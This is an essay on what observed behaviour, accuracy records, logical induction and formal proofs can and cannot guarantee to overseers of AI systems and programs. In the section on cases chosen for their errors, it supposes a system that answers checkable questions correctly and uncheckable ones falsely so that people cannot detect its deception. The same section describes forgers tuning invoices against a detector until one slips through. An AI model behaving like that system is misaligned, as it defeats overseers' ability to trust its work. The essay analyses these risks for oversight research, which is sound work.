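Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, named the three ways of predicting a chess computer. The physical stance uses its physics, the design stance its design, and the intentional stance its goals. The physical stance is impractical for predicting chess moves, but it is the only one that can predict a breakdown, such as a machine failing to respond because it isn't plugged in. The design stance assumes that each part does its job. An opponent who has the program can find its reply to any move by following its instructions, which means running the program by hand.

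The intentional stance also assumes that the design is optimal, so the machine will make the most rational move given its goals and information. That information may include facts about the opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead. At each step from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance, a predictor needs to know less about the machine but has to assume more. The 1997 bug could mislead Kasparov, who had only the intentional stance to rely on, but an engineer with the program could find it.

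Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. He also listed ways an intentional prediction can fail. The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or these may not determine a single best move. The predictor may also be worse than the machine at finding the best move, a difficulty Arbital later named after Vinge. All of these make the next move hard to predict. But the prediction that the machine will win is in doubt only if the predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals, its information, or the quality of its design.

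### Predicting other people

People take the intentional stance towards each other all the time, but philosophers disagree about how. According to the theory theory, people derive their predictions from a body of mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as models. The philosopher Jane Heal, a defender of simulation, compares this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel to find out how the real one will fly. The dispute is about whether people predict one another by reasoning from what they know or by running a model.

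*Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1997) separates two kinds of simulation. In the first, you put yourself in the other person's situation. For example, you can predict a friend's answer to 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum yourself. Nobody disputes that people do this. In the second, which is more controversial, you give your own decision-making process imaginary beliefs and desires that match the other person's, then use the resulting decision as a prediction instead of acting on it.

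If people predicted others by using their own minds to simulate them, they would not need to know any psychology. A predictor whose mind works like the target's, and who imagines the right beliefs and desires, should get the right answer even when the target has a quirk the predictor has never heard of. Stich and Nichols therefore looked at quirks. In a 1975 experiment by Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked a higher price for it than people who had received one without choosing. Other people later watched one of two videos of such a sale, identical except for whether the seller had chosen the ticket. Those who saw the seller choose did not predict a higher price. Loewenstein and Adler asked people to imagine owning a mug and to name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Shortly afterwards they gave the same people the mug and offered to buy it back. People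 asked for more than they had predicted.

Stich and Nichols take these failures as evidence that people were applying an incomplete theory. Heal replies that a predictor's false beliefs can distort a simulation too, but concedes that this does not explain the results, and proposes narrower limits on which mental processes people can simulate. Stich and Nichols see little point in asking which side wins, because the two methods mix easily. For example, somebody might simulate what a friend will come to believe and then apply a theory to predict what the friend will do.

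Whoever is right, simulation works only as far as the two minds are alike, and the mug experiment suggests that it can fail even when the predictor and the target are the same person a few minutes apart. When the target is smarter, simulation doesn't reveal what it will do. If Yudkowsky imagines himself in Kasparov's place, he gets only the best move he can find himself. He gets the same move if he imagines himself as Mr. G, a made-up grandmaster who is good but no world champion. He can't distinguish the two players by simulating them, but he can still predict that Kasparov will beat Mr. G, because that prediction comes from a theory about who is stronger. If the target is very unlike the predictor, the predictor may not even know which beliefs and desires to imagine. Predicting from a theory doesn't require any resemblance, which is why people can predict thermostats.

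### How much does observed behaviour determine?

In chess, everybody knows the rules, so you can predict a lot about the result from a player's known goal and great skill. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind studied a harder case, in which an observer has watched a competent AI system with a known goal in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect, and that it takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility in that model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1. The observer sees the system's decisions and their results but not the model.

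An agent is grounded in an environment, here the one where it trained, if its model gives every possible result of each decision its true probability there. The agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake in every model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

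Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and also affects whether patients recover. The agent is grounded, and the observer knows how patients fared under each treatment. The hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two internal models the agent might have. Each divides the patients into five equally common types, which the observer cannot see.

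| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training result with treatment 0 / 1 | Model A with pressure fixed at 1 | Model B with pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill / well | ill / well | ill / well |
| 2 | 0 | ill / well | ill / ill | well / ill |
| 3 | 0 | well / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| 4 | 1 | well / well | well / well | well / well |
| 5 | 0 | ill / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
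| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit the training results perfectly. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing. For the other three types, nobody has seen what happens at level 1, so the models can differ. An agent with model A will choose treatment 1, and an agent with model B will choose treatment 0.

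Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when somebody fixes part of the environment in this way. Call the fixed condition z, and let c be whatever else the agent can see about the case. For a decision d, let s be the share of training cases with both c and z, r the share without z, and u the average utility in the cases with both. Let s′, r′ and u′ be the same quantities for another decision, d′. The observer can rule out d′ if and only if, for some d,

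u·s / (s + r) > (u′·s′ + r′) / (s′ + r′).

The left side is the lowest average utility that d could have in any model that fits the observations, with a utility of 0 for every case in which nobody has seen what d does under condition z. The right side is the highest that d′ could have, with a utility of 1 for every unseen case. So the observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. When no alternative passes this test, there are always models like A and B that fit all the observations but in which different decisions are best.

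In the medical example, the agent sees nothing else about the patient, so s + r = 1. At level 1, which covered 40% of the training patients, treatment 1 cured everybody and treatment 0 cured half. The worst case for treatment 1 is therefore 0.4, and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues call the difference, −0.4, the minimum preference gap. With the treatments swapped, the worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2 and the best case for treatment 1 is 1, so the gap is −0.8. Since neither gap is above zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

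With more relevant data, the observer could have predicted the agent's choice with certainty. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates at that level, the worst case for treatment 1 would have been better than the best case for treatment 0.

The example also shows that predicting the outcome depends on the agent's model being correct. Under both models in the table, the better treatment cures 80% of patients. If the agent's model were correct and you knew only that it was A or B, you could predict an 80% recovery rate without knowing which treatment the agent would pick, just as you can predict arriving at the airport. But grounding only guarantees that the model is correct about the training environment. If the agent believes model A but model B is true, it will choose treatment 1, and 40% of patients will recover.

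### Weaker assumptions

Real agents may misjudge probabilities, or pursue something slightly different from what their developers measured. Bellot and colleagues worked out how the minimum gaps change in these cases, and when the environment changes in other ways.

| What the observer knows | Minimum gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Minimum gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded and the drug fixes the level at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
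| The same, but the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The same, but the proxy may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 | −1 |
| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |
| In the new population, 90% of patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

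A gap of −1 means that the observations don't constrain the agent's preference at all. The gap is −1 whenever something in the environment changes and the observer has no idea how, regardless of the training data. The results also cover an agent that only roughly maximises utility and may miss small differences. For such an agent, the observer has to show that one decision beats another by more than the agent's margin of error.

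An observer can narrow the range by watching the agent in several environments, especially if experimenters have fixed some of the relevant conditions there, or by knowing which parts of the environment have no hidden common cause. But some beliefs stay hidden however long the observer watches. For example, the observer may want to know whether the agent believes its decision would have served a patient equally well if the patient had belonged to another group. The possible answers always cover a range of width 1 that includes zero, which means no difference. So the observer can never conclude that the agent believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is anywhere near fair.

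These worst-case bounds cover every model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer with good reasons to think some models more likely than others could make a useful guess where the theorem rules out certainty. But the paper doesn't provide those reasons, and a guess isn't enough for an overseer who wants a guarantee.

### When the goal is a guess

All these methods start from the agent's goal and competence, but people have to infer those too, and can get them wrong. Dennett pointed out that you can infer a desire from an action only if you assume a belief, and vice versa. If an AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice, it may have wanted to pay only honest bills and believed this one was honest, or it may not have cared. Dennett also observed that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knew or wanted, and question its rationality only later. It is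 therefore easy to keep a wrong idea of an agent's goal for a long time by explaining away failed predictions.

A mistake about the agent's goal does more harm when the agent is more competent. If your friend secretly wants you to miss your flight, their knowledge of the city makes you more likely to miss it. The fourth row of the table above shows the same problem in numbers, since an observer who can't connect the agent's real goal to anything measured learns nothing from watching it.

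An observer can test a supposed goal by varying the circumstances. If the actions change and the result stays the same, the system is probably aiming at that result. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* argued that this is how anyone could tell that a sealed box contained a thermostat. Similarly, if a chess program beats many opponents in very different games, its record is very hard to explain unless it is selecting moves that win. The guess at the goal doesn't have to be perfect. With a proxy that counted 90% of recoveries, the minimum gaps fell from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82, so the observations still carried some information. Some predictions hardly depend on the final goal. In an Arbital example, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could reasonably infer that the cables carried electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was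 for.

I think this reply is sufficient for chess, because every new position follows the same rules as the positions in the program's track record.

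## What does a record of accuracy tell you about an answer not yet computed?

A good record of accuracy is a reason to expect a system's next answer to be right, but it hardly helps you guess what that answer will be. You can predict from a calculator's record that it will multiply 7,391 by 8,264 correctly, but not what the product will be.

The same holds when you are unsure of the answer. Suppose a system has answered 99% of a long series of yes-or-no questions correctly. You are about to ask it a new one, and you think there is a 70% chance that the correct answer is "yes". Suppose too that the system is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with your reasons for leaning towards "yes". It can say "yes" correctly or by mistake, so the probability that it says "yes" is

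0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

Your forecast that the system will answer "yes", 69.6%, is almost the same as your forecast that "yes" is correct. If the system were right only half the time, you would forecast a 50% chance of it answering "yes", whatever you thought about the question.

The record matters much more once the system has answered. If the answer is "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct rises from 70% to 0.693 / 0.696, or 99.6%. If the answer is "no", that probability falls to 0.007 / 0.304, or 2.3%. You have a 69.6% chance of ending up at 99.6% and a 30.4% chance of ending up at 2.3%, which averages out at 70%. You know the answer will change your view a lot, but the changes you expect must cancel out, because otherwise you should have changed your view already.

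### Adopting an expert's probability

Many sources give a probability instead of a flat answer. The simplest rule for using one is that when you learn that an expert's probability is p, yours should become p. The philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman set out a version of this rule in the 1980s. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such rules Reflection principles and write them as

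π(· | P = ρ) = ρ.

Here π stands for your probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they are, and ρ for one set the expert might have. Given that the expert's probabilities are ρ, yours should be ρ too.

The rule makes sense only if the expert has already accounted for everything you know. The yes-or-no system had not accounted for your own reasons for expecting "yes", so when it output "yes", your confidence in that answer ended up slightly above 99%.

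Reflection also leads to a contradiction if the expert is modest, meaning not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose Ann is the best-informed person in the room but is only 70% sure that she is. If you learn that the expert's opinions are Ann's, Reflection requires you to adopt all of them, so you must be only 70% sure of something you have just learned for certain. Several philosophers have therefore proposed New Reflection, under which you adopt the opinions Ann would have if she also learned that the expert's opinions are hers.

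New Reflection removes the contradiction, but it also counts forecasters who are always wrong as experts. Suppose a forecaster always gives 80% to the side of a coin that isn't showing, while you give each side 50%. Anyone who learns the forecast, including the forecaster, can work out which side is showing. The two of you would then agree, so you satisfy New Reflection. But if you let this forecaster bet a dollar for you at even odds, you would lose it every time.

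Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions, which they call Value. You defer to an expert if, for every possible decision, you expect to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using your own. A modest expert can pass this test. Suppose you give heads 50%, while a forecaster gives heads 90% when the coin shows heads and tails 80% when it shows tails. The forecaster's probabilities are always closer to the truth than yours, so you would let the forecaster decide any bet on the coin.

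They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates, Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E_π is yours. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, you should have an estimate of at least t yourself. It isn't enough for this to hold for the probabilities of statements. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible outcomes in which it does hold for all of those, including conditional ones. Yet whatever the expert's opinions turn out to be, the expert would accept a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the outcome, and you would expect to lose 0.26 on it. They also prove that Value is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

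A system with a 99% record can still fail this test. If the yes-or-no system treats its own answers as certain, it will stake $1,000 to win $1 on a "yes" that has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of more than $3.

A record can also show that an expert's figures are useful but need adjusting. Suppose a forecaster says either 75% or 25%, and it rains on 90% of the days with the higher forecast and 10% of the days with the lower. You would rather let this forecaster choose your bets on rain than choose them without a forecast. But if you have seen the record, you should read "75%" as 90%.

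### Which cases does the record cover?

Most deference is limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues give the example of deferring to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out the bananas you bought last weekend. An accuracy figure likewise applies only to the distribution of cases it was measured on. Suppose 98% of the questions in the yes-or-no system's record were easy ones, which it always got right, and 2% were hard ones, on which it did no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy was 98% + 1% = 99%. If your new question is a hard one, the system's answer gives you no evidence and you should stay at 70%.

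Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs people tested a system on and those it receives in use. In this example, the proportion of hard questions changed but the system did not. You would have seen the risk in the record if somebody had reported accuracy on the hard questions separately, but that requires knowing in advance what makes a question hard for the system. Questions about what you will do are a special case, since your answer may depend on what you expect the system to say.

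A system with a record of high accuracy can still be unreliable on rare events, even when the new cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose a company uses an AI system to look for a kind of fraud that occurs in about one invoice in a million. At 99.9% accuracy, the system can make 1,000 mistakes in a million invoices. If it is equally accurate on honest and fraudulent invoices, it will almost certainly flag the fraud, but it will also flag about 1,000 honest invoices, so each flagged invoice has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent. If it is less accurate on fraudulent invoices, the fraud could easily be one of the mistakes. A program that never flagged anything would miss every fraud and still be 99.9999% accurate.

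An overseer deciding whether to let an AI agent make payments might worry about a ruinous one that comes up once in a million payments. An agent with 99.9% overall accuracy could still make that payment every time the occasion arises. Even a record of n cases with no failures rules out only failure rates well above 1 in n.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Researchers at Google measured how unreliable AI models can be even when they score high on single answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Questions in a group set the same task but differ in names, clause order or picture layout. Each model answered each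 question six times, without tools.

The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. A stricter score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. The researchers estimated the score by calculating, for each question, the probability that four answers drawn at random from the model's six would all be correct, then multiplying the results for the four questions. If one of a group's 24 answers is wrong, 96% are still correct, but the group's score falls to one third.

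If the best models made errors independently on 3% of answers, they would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. They do better because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. For those questions, a forecast based on the model's overall accuracy is badly wrong, but one based on its record on the same question would be very accurate.

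Yet a model that fails one question in a group seldom fails the others. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on whole groups, barely above the 77.4% expected if it failed the four questions independently. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any mistakes had them on only one question, and the model got the other three right every time. So success on three versions of a task is weak evidence that a model will succeed on every other version.

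Asking a second model may not help much, because models tend to fail on the same version of a question. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. Of the 108 answers to that question, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

People also can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to tell where a model will be as accurate as its record. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning and most accurate on questions about images, while the order was reversed for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the hardest tasks for the models but among the easiest for people.

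### Cases chosen for their errors

These scores do not measure how often the models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty and acknowledge that the set isn't a sample of ordinary use. A question qualified only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong in four tries. The researchers also favored questions people could solve, keeping a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. Even on those original questions, individual people were right 91% of the time, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the whole exam.

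Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. None of the 18 was on the test panel, although the researchers used answers from models in the exam when they checked the questions and decided which to drop. The newer models also made mistakes, so questions chosen because older models got them wrong can reveal weaknesses in newer ones.

An attacker can select cases in the same way. If a fraud detector misses 1% of forged invoices, a forger can try different forgeries on a copy of it until one gets through, and send only that one. The detector then catches none of the invoices this forger sends, though its recorded accuracy may still be 99%. The attack is easier if the detector makes the same mistake every time, as the models often did in the exam.

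A system could also choose when to give wrong answers. Suppose it can identify the questions whose answers people can check, and it answers those correctly and the rest falsely. Its record would be perfect, but people could not use it to judge the answers they cannot check, which are the ones they most need to trust.

A milder version of this problem can arise without dishonesty. A record of accuracy includes only cases in which somebody found out the right answer, and these may be easier than the unsettled ones. Since an answer nobody has computed is not in the record, whether the record is a guide to it depends on what the settled and unsettled cases have in common.

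### A market in unfinished computations

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed to assign probabilities to the results of long computations, is a general theory of learning from finished cases. It uses an imaginary market in mathematical statements, such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7". A share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market sets a price for every statement, and a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%.

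A separate process slowly proves statements and adds them to a public list. It can, for example, run a program to the end and record its output. Good prices should assign high probabilities to these statements long before they appear on the list.

A trader is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares each day, based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. It is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. Each way of assigning true or false to the statements gives a possible value for the trader's holdings, provided the assignment follows the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it makes unbounded profit while risking only a bounded loss.

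A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

If a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. The trader's possible losses would grow until the statement appeared on the list. From then on it would make a sure profit of 50 cents a day, so this market fails the criterion.

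A trader can also profit without knowing whether a statement is true. If the market prices a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 30, the trader can buy one share of each for 70 cents and be sure of getting a dollar. So even if each trader understands only one small pattern, the prices still have to fit all the patterns that efficient traders could use.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. It works through a list of all efficient traders, adding more each day. It limits each trader to a budget and combines their orders into those of one large trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Then it finds prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit.

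The theory guarantees that such prices exist by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. Suppose the box with the red and green lamps lights the red lamp on a certain day if and only if that day's price for "red" is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and switch abruptly to selling at 50 cents, they would want to trade at every price. If they have to switch gradually, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between. For a series of such boxes, one for each day, the price of "red" approaches 50 cents and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 50 cents it is on.

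### What the prices anticipate

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other results from the criterion, including one about a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program proves it for any single input, but the running time may grow enormously from one input to the next. A logical inductor's price on day n for the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program won't finish on that input until millions of days later.

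The argument uses a trader who buys one share whenever the current statement costs less than 99 cents, waits for the program to finish, collects a dollar and starts again. If the price fell below 99 cents infinitely often, the trader would make at least a cent infinitely often while never risking more than a dollar. No efficient trader can make money this way against a logical inductor, so after some day the price never falls below 99 cents. The same argument works for any other price below a dollar, such as 99.9 cents.

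The prices might not show whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2. But the prices of the three answers will add up to about a dollar, and if the program tends to output 2 when some quicker program outputs 17, the prices will reflect that too.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to prove them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's results, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before finding a proof. The program's record likewise justifies confidence in each new case, but only a proof would justify certainty that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The market never becomes certain of this general statement, because the price of a statement that can't be proved always settles below a dollar.

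If there is no pattern to find, the prices approach frequencies. Suppose a sequence of digits of π lies much too far along for anyone to compute in time. Suppose also, though nobody has proved it, that no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which more or less than a tenth of the digits are 7s. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Once somebody computes a particular digit, the price of the statement about it goes to a dollar if the digit is a 7 and to zero if it isn't.

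Garrabrant and colleagues also show how a good forecaster can have a terrible record. In their example, the first statement depends on whether one distant digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on another digit, the next hundred on another, and so on. A forecaster who can't compute these digits should give every statement 50%. But if the block of a billion statements turns out true, at least 90% of all the statements so far will have been true, and if the next block turns out false, at least 90% will have been false. After the block of a billion, the record contains more than a billion statements but depends on only ten digits, so a long record can contain far less evidence than its length suggests.

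The calibration results for logical inductors come with conditions. Among the statements to which a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80%, the share that are true approaches 80% if that share converges. The inductor also has no systematic bias on any series of statements where it can determine whether the earlier ones are true before it assigns a probability to the next.

Logical induction cannot solve the halting problem, but it can make forecasts about programs that never halt. Suppose a program never halts on any of a series of inputs, and nobody can prove this. A logical inductor never becomes certain of it either, but the probability it gives to the program halting within a million steps, or within any other number of steps that a fixed formula sets for each input, approaches zero.

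### Trusting your later beliefs

*Deference Done Right* includes your future beliefs among the experts you might defer to. You can expect to know more later, but you can't yet know what you will think. The same is true of a logical inductor, whose later prices will reflect more proofs and computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for a statement today approaches its expected price for that statement later. If the price is 40 cents today, the expected price next month is close to 40 cents. The possible price changes roughly average out to zero, as the possible changes in your view did in the yes-or-no example.

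They also prove a conditional result, which they summarise roughly as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Suppose a logical inductor now assigns a low probability to a statement φ. Its current probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ more than 95%, will still be at least about 95%. This formula has the same form as Total Trust, with the later inductor as the expert.

The exact theorem accounts for statements about the later beliefs. Suppose φ is the statement "my later probability for φ will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so a logical inductor that assumes this outcome gives φ a probability near zero. It generally trusts its later beliefs, except where holding the belief would make the statement false. A person who defers to an accurate source can make the same exception for questions about what the source will say.

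### Guarantees without a date

All these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if you set every price to zero on day 23 and left all the other days alone, the market would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee good prices on any particular day.

No general method can calculate how long you have to wait for the price of a provable statement to stay close to a dollar. Suppose somebody had a program that could work out, for every provable statement, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents, 99.9 cents or any other level below a dollar. They could then find out whether any given statement was provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price was lower than it should have been by then. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement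 settles below a dollar. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they never intended it for that. Nobody can direct it to concentrate on one question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The inventors compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run. Solomonoff's method covers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those that are simple and predict accurately. Practical machine-learning methods that combine the outputs of many predictors use much the same idea, and Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will inspire practical methods too.

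For an overseer, not knowing when a logical inductor will become accurate matters more than how slow it is. A logical inductor can be badly wrong about any finite number of programs and still satisfy the logical induction criterion, but an overseer usually has to decide about one program now. Even a forecaster that only ever makes a few mistakes might make one on that program if an attacker chose it.

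## What does a proof about a program guarantee?

A proof guarantees that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. An overseer who has to decide about one program now will therefore find a proof more useful than a record of accuracy. Researchers who looked for bugs in verified software found almost none in what people had proved. The bugs were in the specifications, the assumptions and the unverified code around the verified part.

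### A proof about a short loop

Suppose an account holds *a* dollars and each payment costs *b* dollars. This program works out how many payments the account can cover, *q*, and how much money will be left over, *r*:

```
q = 0
r = a
while r ≥ b:
    r = r − b
    q = q + 1
```

A precondition is a statement that must be true before the program starts. Here, *a* and *b* must be whole numbers, with *a* at least 0 and *b* at least 1. A postcondition is a statement that should be true when the program finishes, in this case that *a* = *q*·*b* + *r*, with *r* at least 0 and less than *b*. To prove that the precondition leads to the postcondition, we need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and after every pass. The invariant here is that *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and *r* is at least 0.

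1. Before the first pass, *q* is 0 and *r* is *a*. The invariant then reads *a* = 0·*b* + *a*, which is true, and *r* is at least 0 because *a* is.
2. Suppose the invariant is true and the program makes another pass. The new values are *q* + 1 and *r* − *b*, and (*q* + 1)·*b* + (*r* − *b*) = *q*·*b* + *r* = *a*. The new *r* is at least 0, because the program makes a pass only when *r* is at least *b*.
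3. The loop stops only when *r* is less than *b*. Together with the invariant, that gives the postcondition.
4. Each pass lowers *r* by at least 1 and never takes it below 0, so the loop must stop.

These steps cover infinitely many pairs of numbers without anyone running the program on them. The postcondition also determines the answer. With $100 and payments of $7, only *q* = 14 and *r* = 2 satisfy it.

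The guarantee depends on the precondition. If *b* is 0, the first three steps still work, but the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. The guarantee also covers only what the postcondition states. If we had required only *a* = *q*·*b* + *r*, a program that set *q* to 0 and *r* to *a* and then stopped would have passed.

### Static analysis

The algebra above is easy once somebody has found the invariant, but finding it can be hard. Static analysis avoids this work by using a tool that examines the code without running it and tracks rough facts, such as the range of each variable.

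Suppose *a* is between 0 and 100 and *b* is between 1 and 10. Whenever the program starts a pass, *r* is between 1 and 100. A tool that tracks only these ranges will calculate that *r* − *b* could be anything from −9 to 99, and will warn that the balance might become negative. This is a false alarm, because the program subtracts *b* only when *r* is at least *b*. A tool that also tracked how *r* compares with *b* would avoid the false alarm but would need more computation.

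Because of Rice's theorem, no tool can always answer such questions correctly. A sound analyser deals with this by overestimating what the program might do. If it gives no warning, the error it looks for can't happen, but a warning may be a false alarm.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run a stranger's program safely. The user first publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read and write only its own part of memory. The producer writes a program, finds the invariants and sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The user's computer works out from the program's text what the proof has to establish, then runs a small checker to confirm that it does.

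For the payment loop, the producer would have to find the invariant, while the checker would only have to do the algebra. The user doesn't have to trust the producer or know how they found the proof. If somebody alters the program before it reaches the user, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the rule. But the user still has to trust the checker and choose the right rule.

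### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers over three years.

Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, generated random C programs. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so Csmith used cautious static analysis to discard any code that might include such an operation. Each program therefore had only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote showed which. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed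 on some valid programs and mistranslated others without reporting an error.

CompCert's mistranslations included six bugs in its unverified front end. One reversed the result of a function that compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in every other compiler's middle section, which rewrites programs to make them faster, but they found none like these in CompCert. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof. By early 2011, Csmith had found no mistranslations in the development version after about six years of processor time. Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers or recursion, so it could have missed mistakes there. But it had found mistranslations in all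 the other compilers with the same kinds of program.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers, which must follow a protocol to stay consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

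| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 |
| Tools that ran the verification | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The protocols themselves | 0 |

The researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but it is still impressive that the researchers found none in the prototypes.

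One bug in Verdi erased the old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another bug made a server run out of stack memory when a second server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover memory use. Some of the verified mergesorts can crash for the same reason.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca's group changed seven lines to remove the code that caught duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew this and had never meant to guarantee that each request would run only once. A worse problem was that the program that ran IronFleet's theorem prover reported success if the prover crashed, even when the code contained a false claim.

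Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and the tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Because of the proof, they knew which code they didn't need to test and could concentrate on a few hundred lines at the boundary.

### What the seL4 proof cost

An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine, so a bug in it can damage any part of the system. In 2009, researchers finished the first proof of the seL4 kernel, which covered 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof was 200,000 lines long and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. Developing the kernel took a little over two of those person-years, and the proof took about 20. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification started in earnest, and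 verification found another 144.

The team also had to update the proof when the code changed. One later change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. By then the team had also proved that the machine instructions matched the C code, so they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct. A sound static analysis gave an upper limit on how long each request to the kernel could take. The team still assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly.

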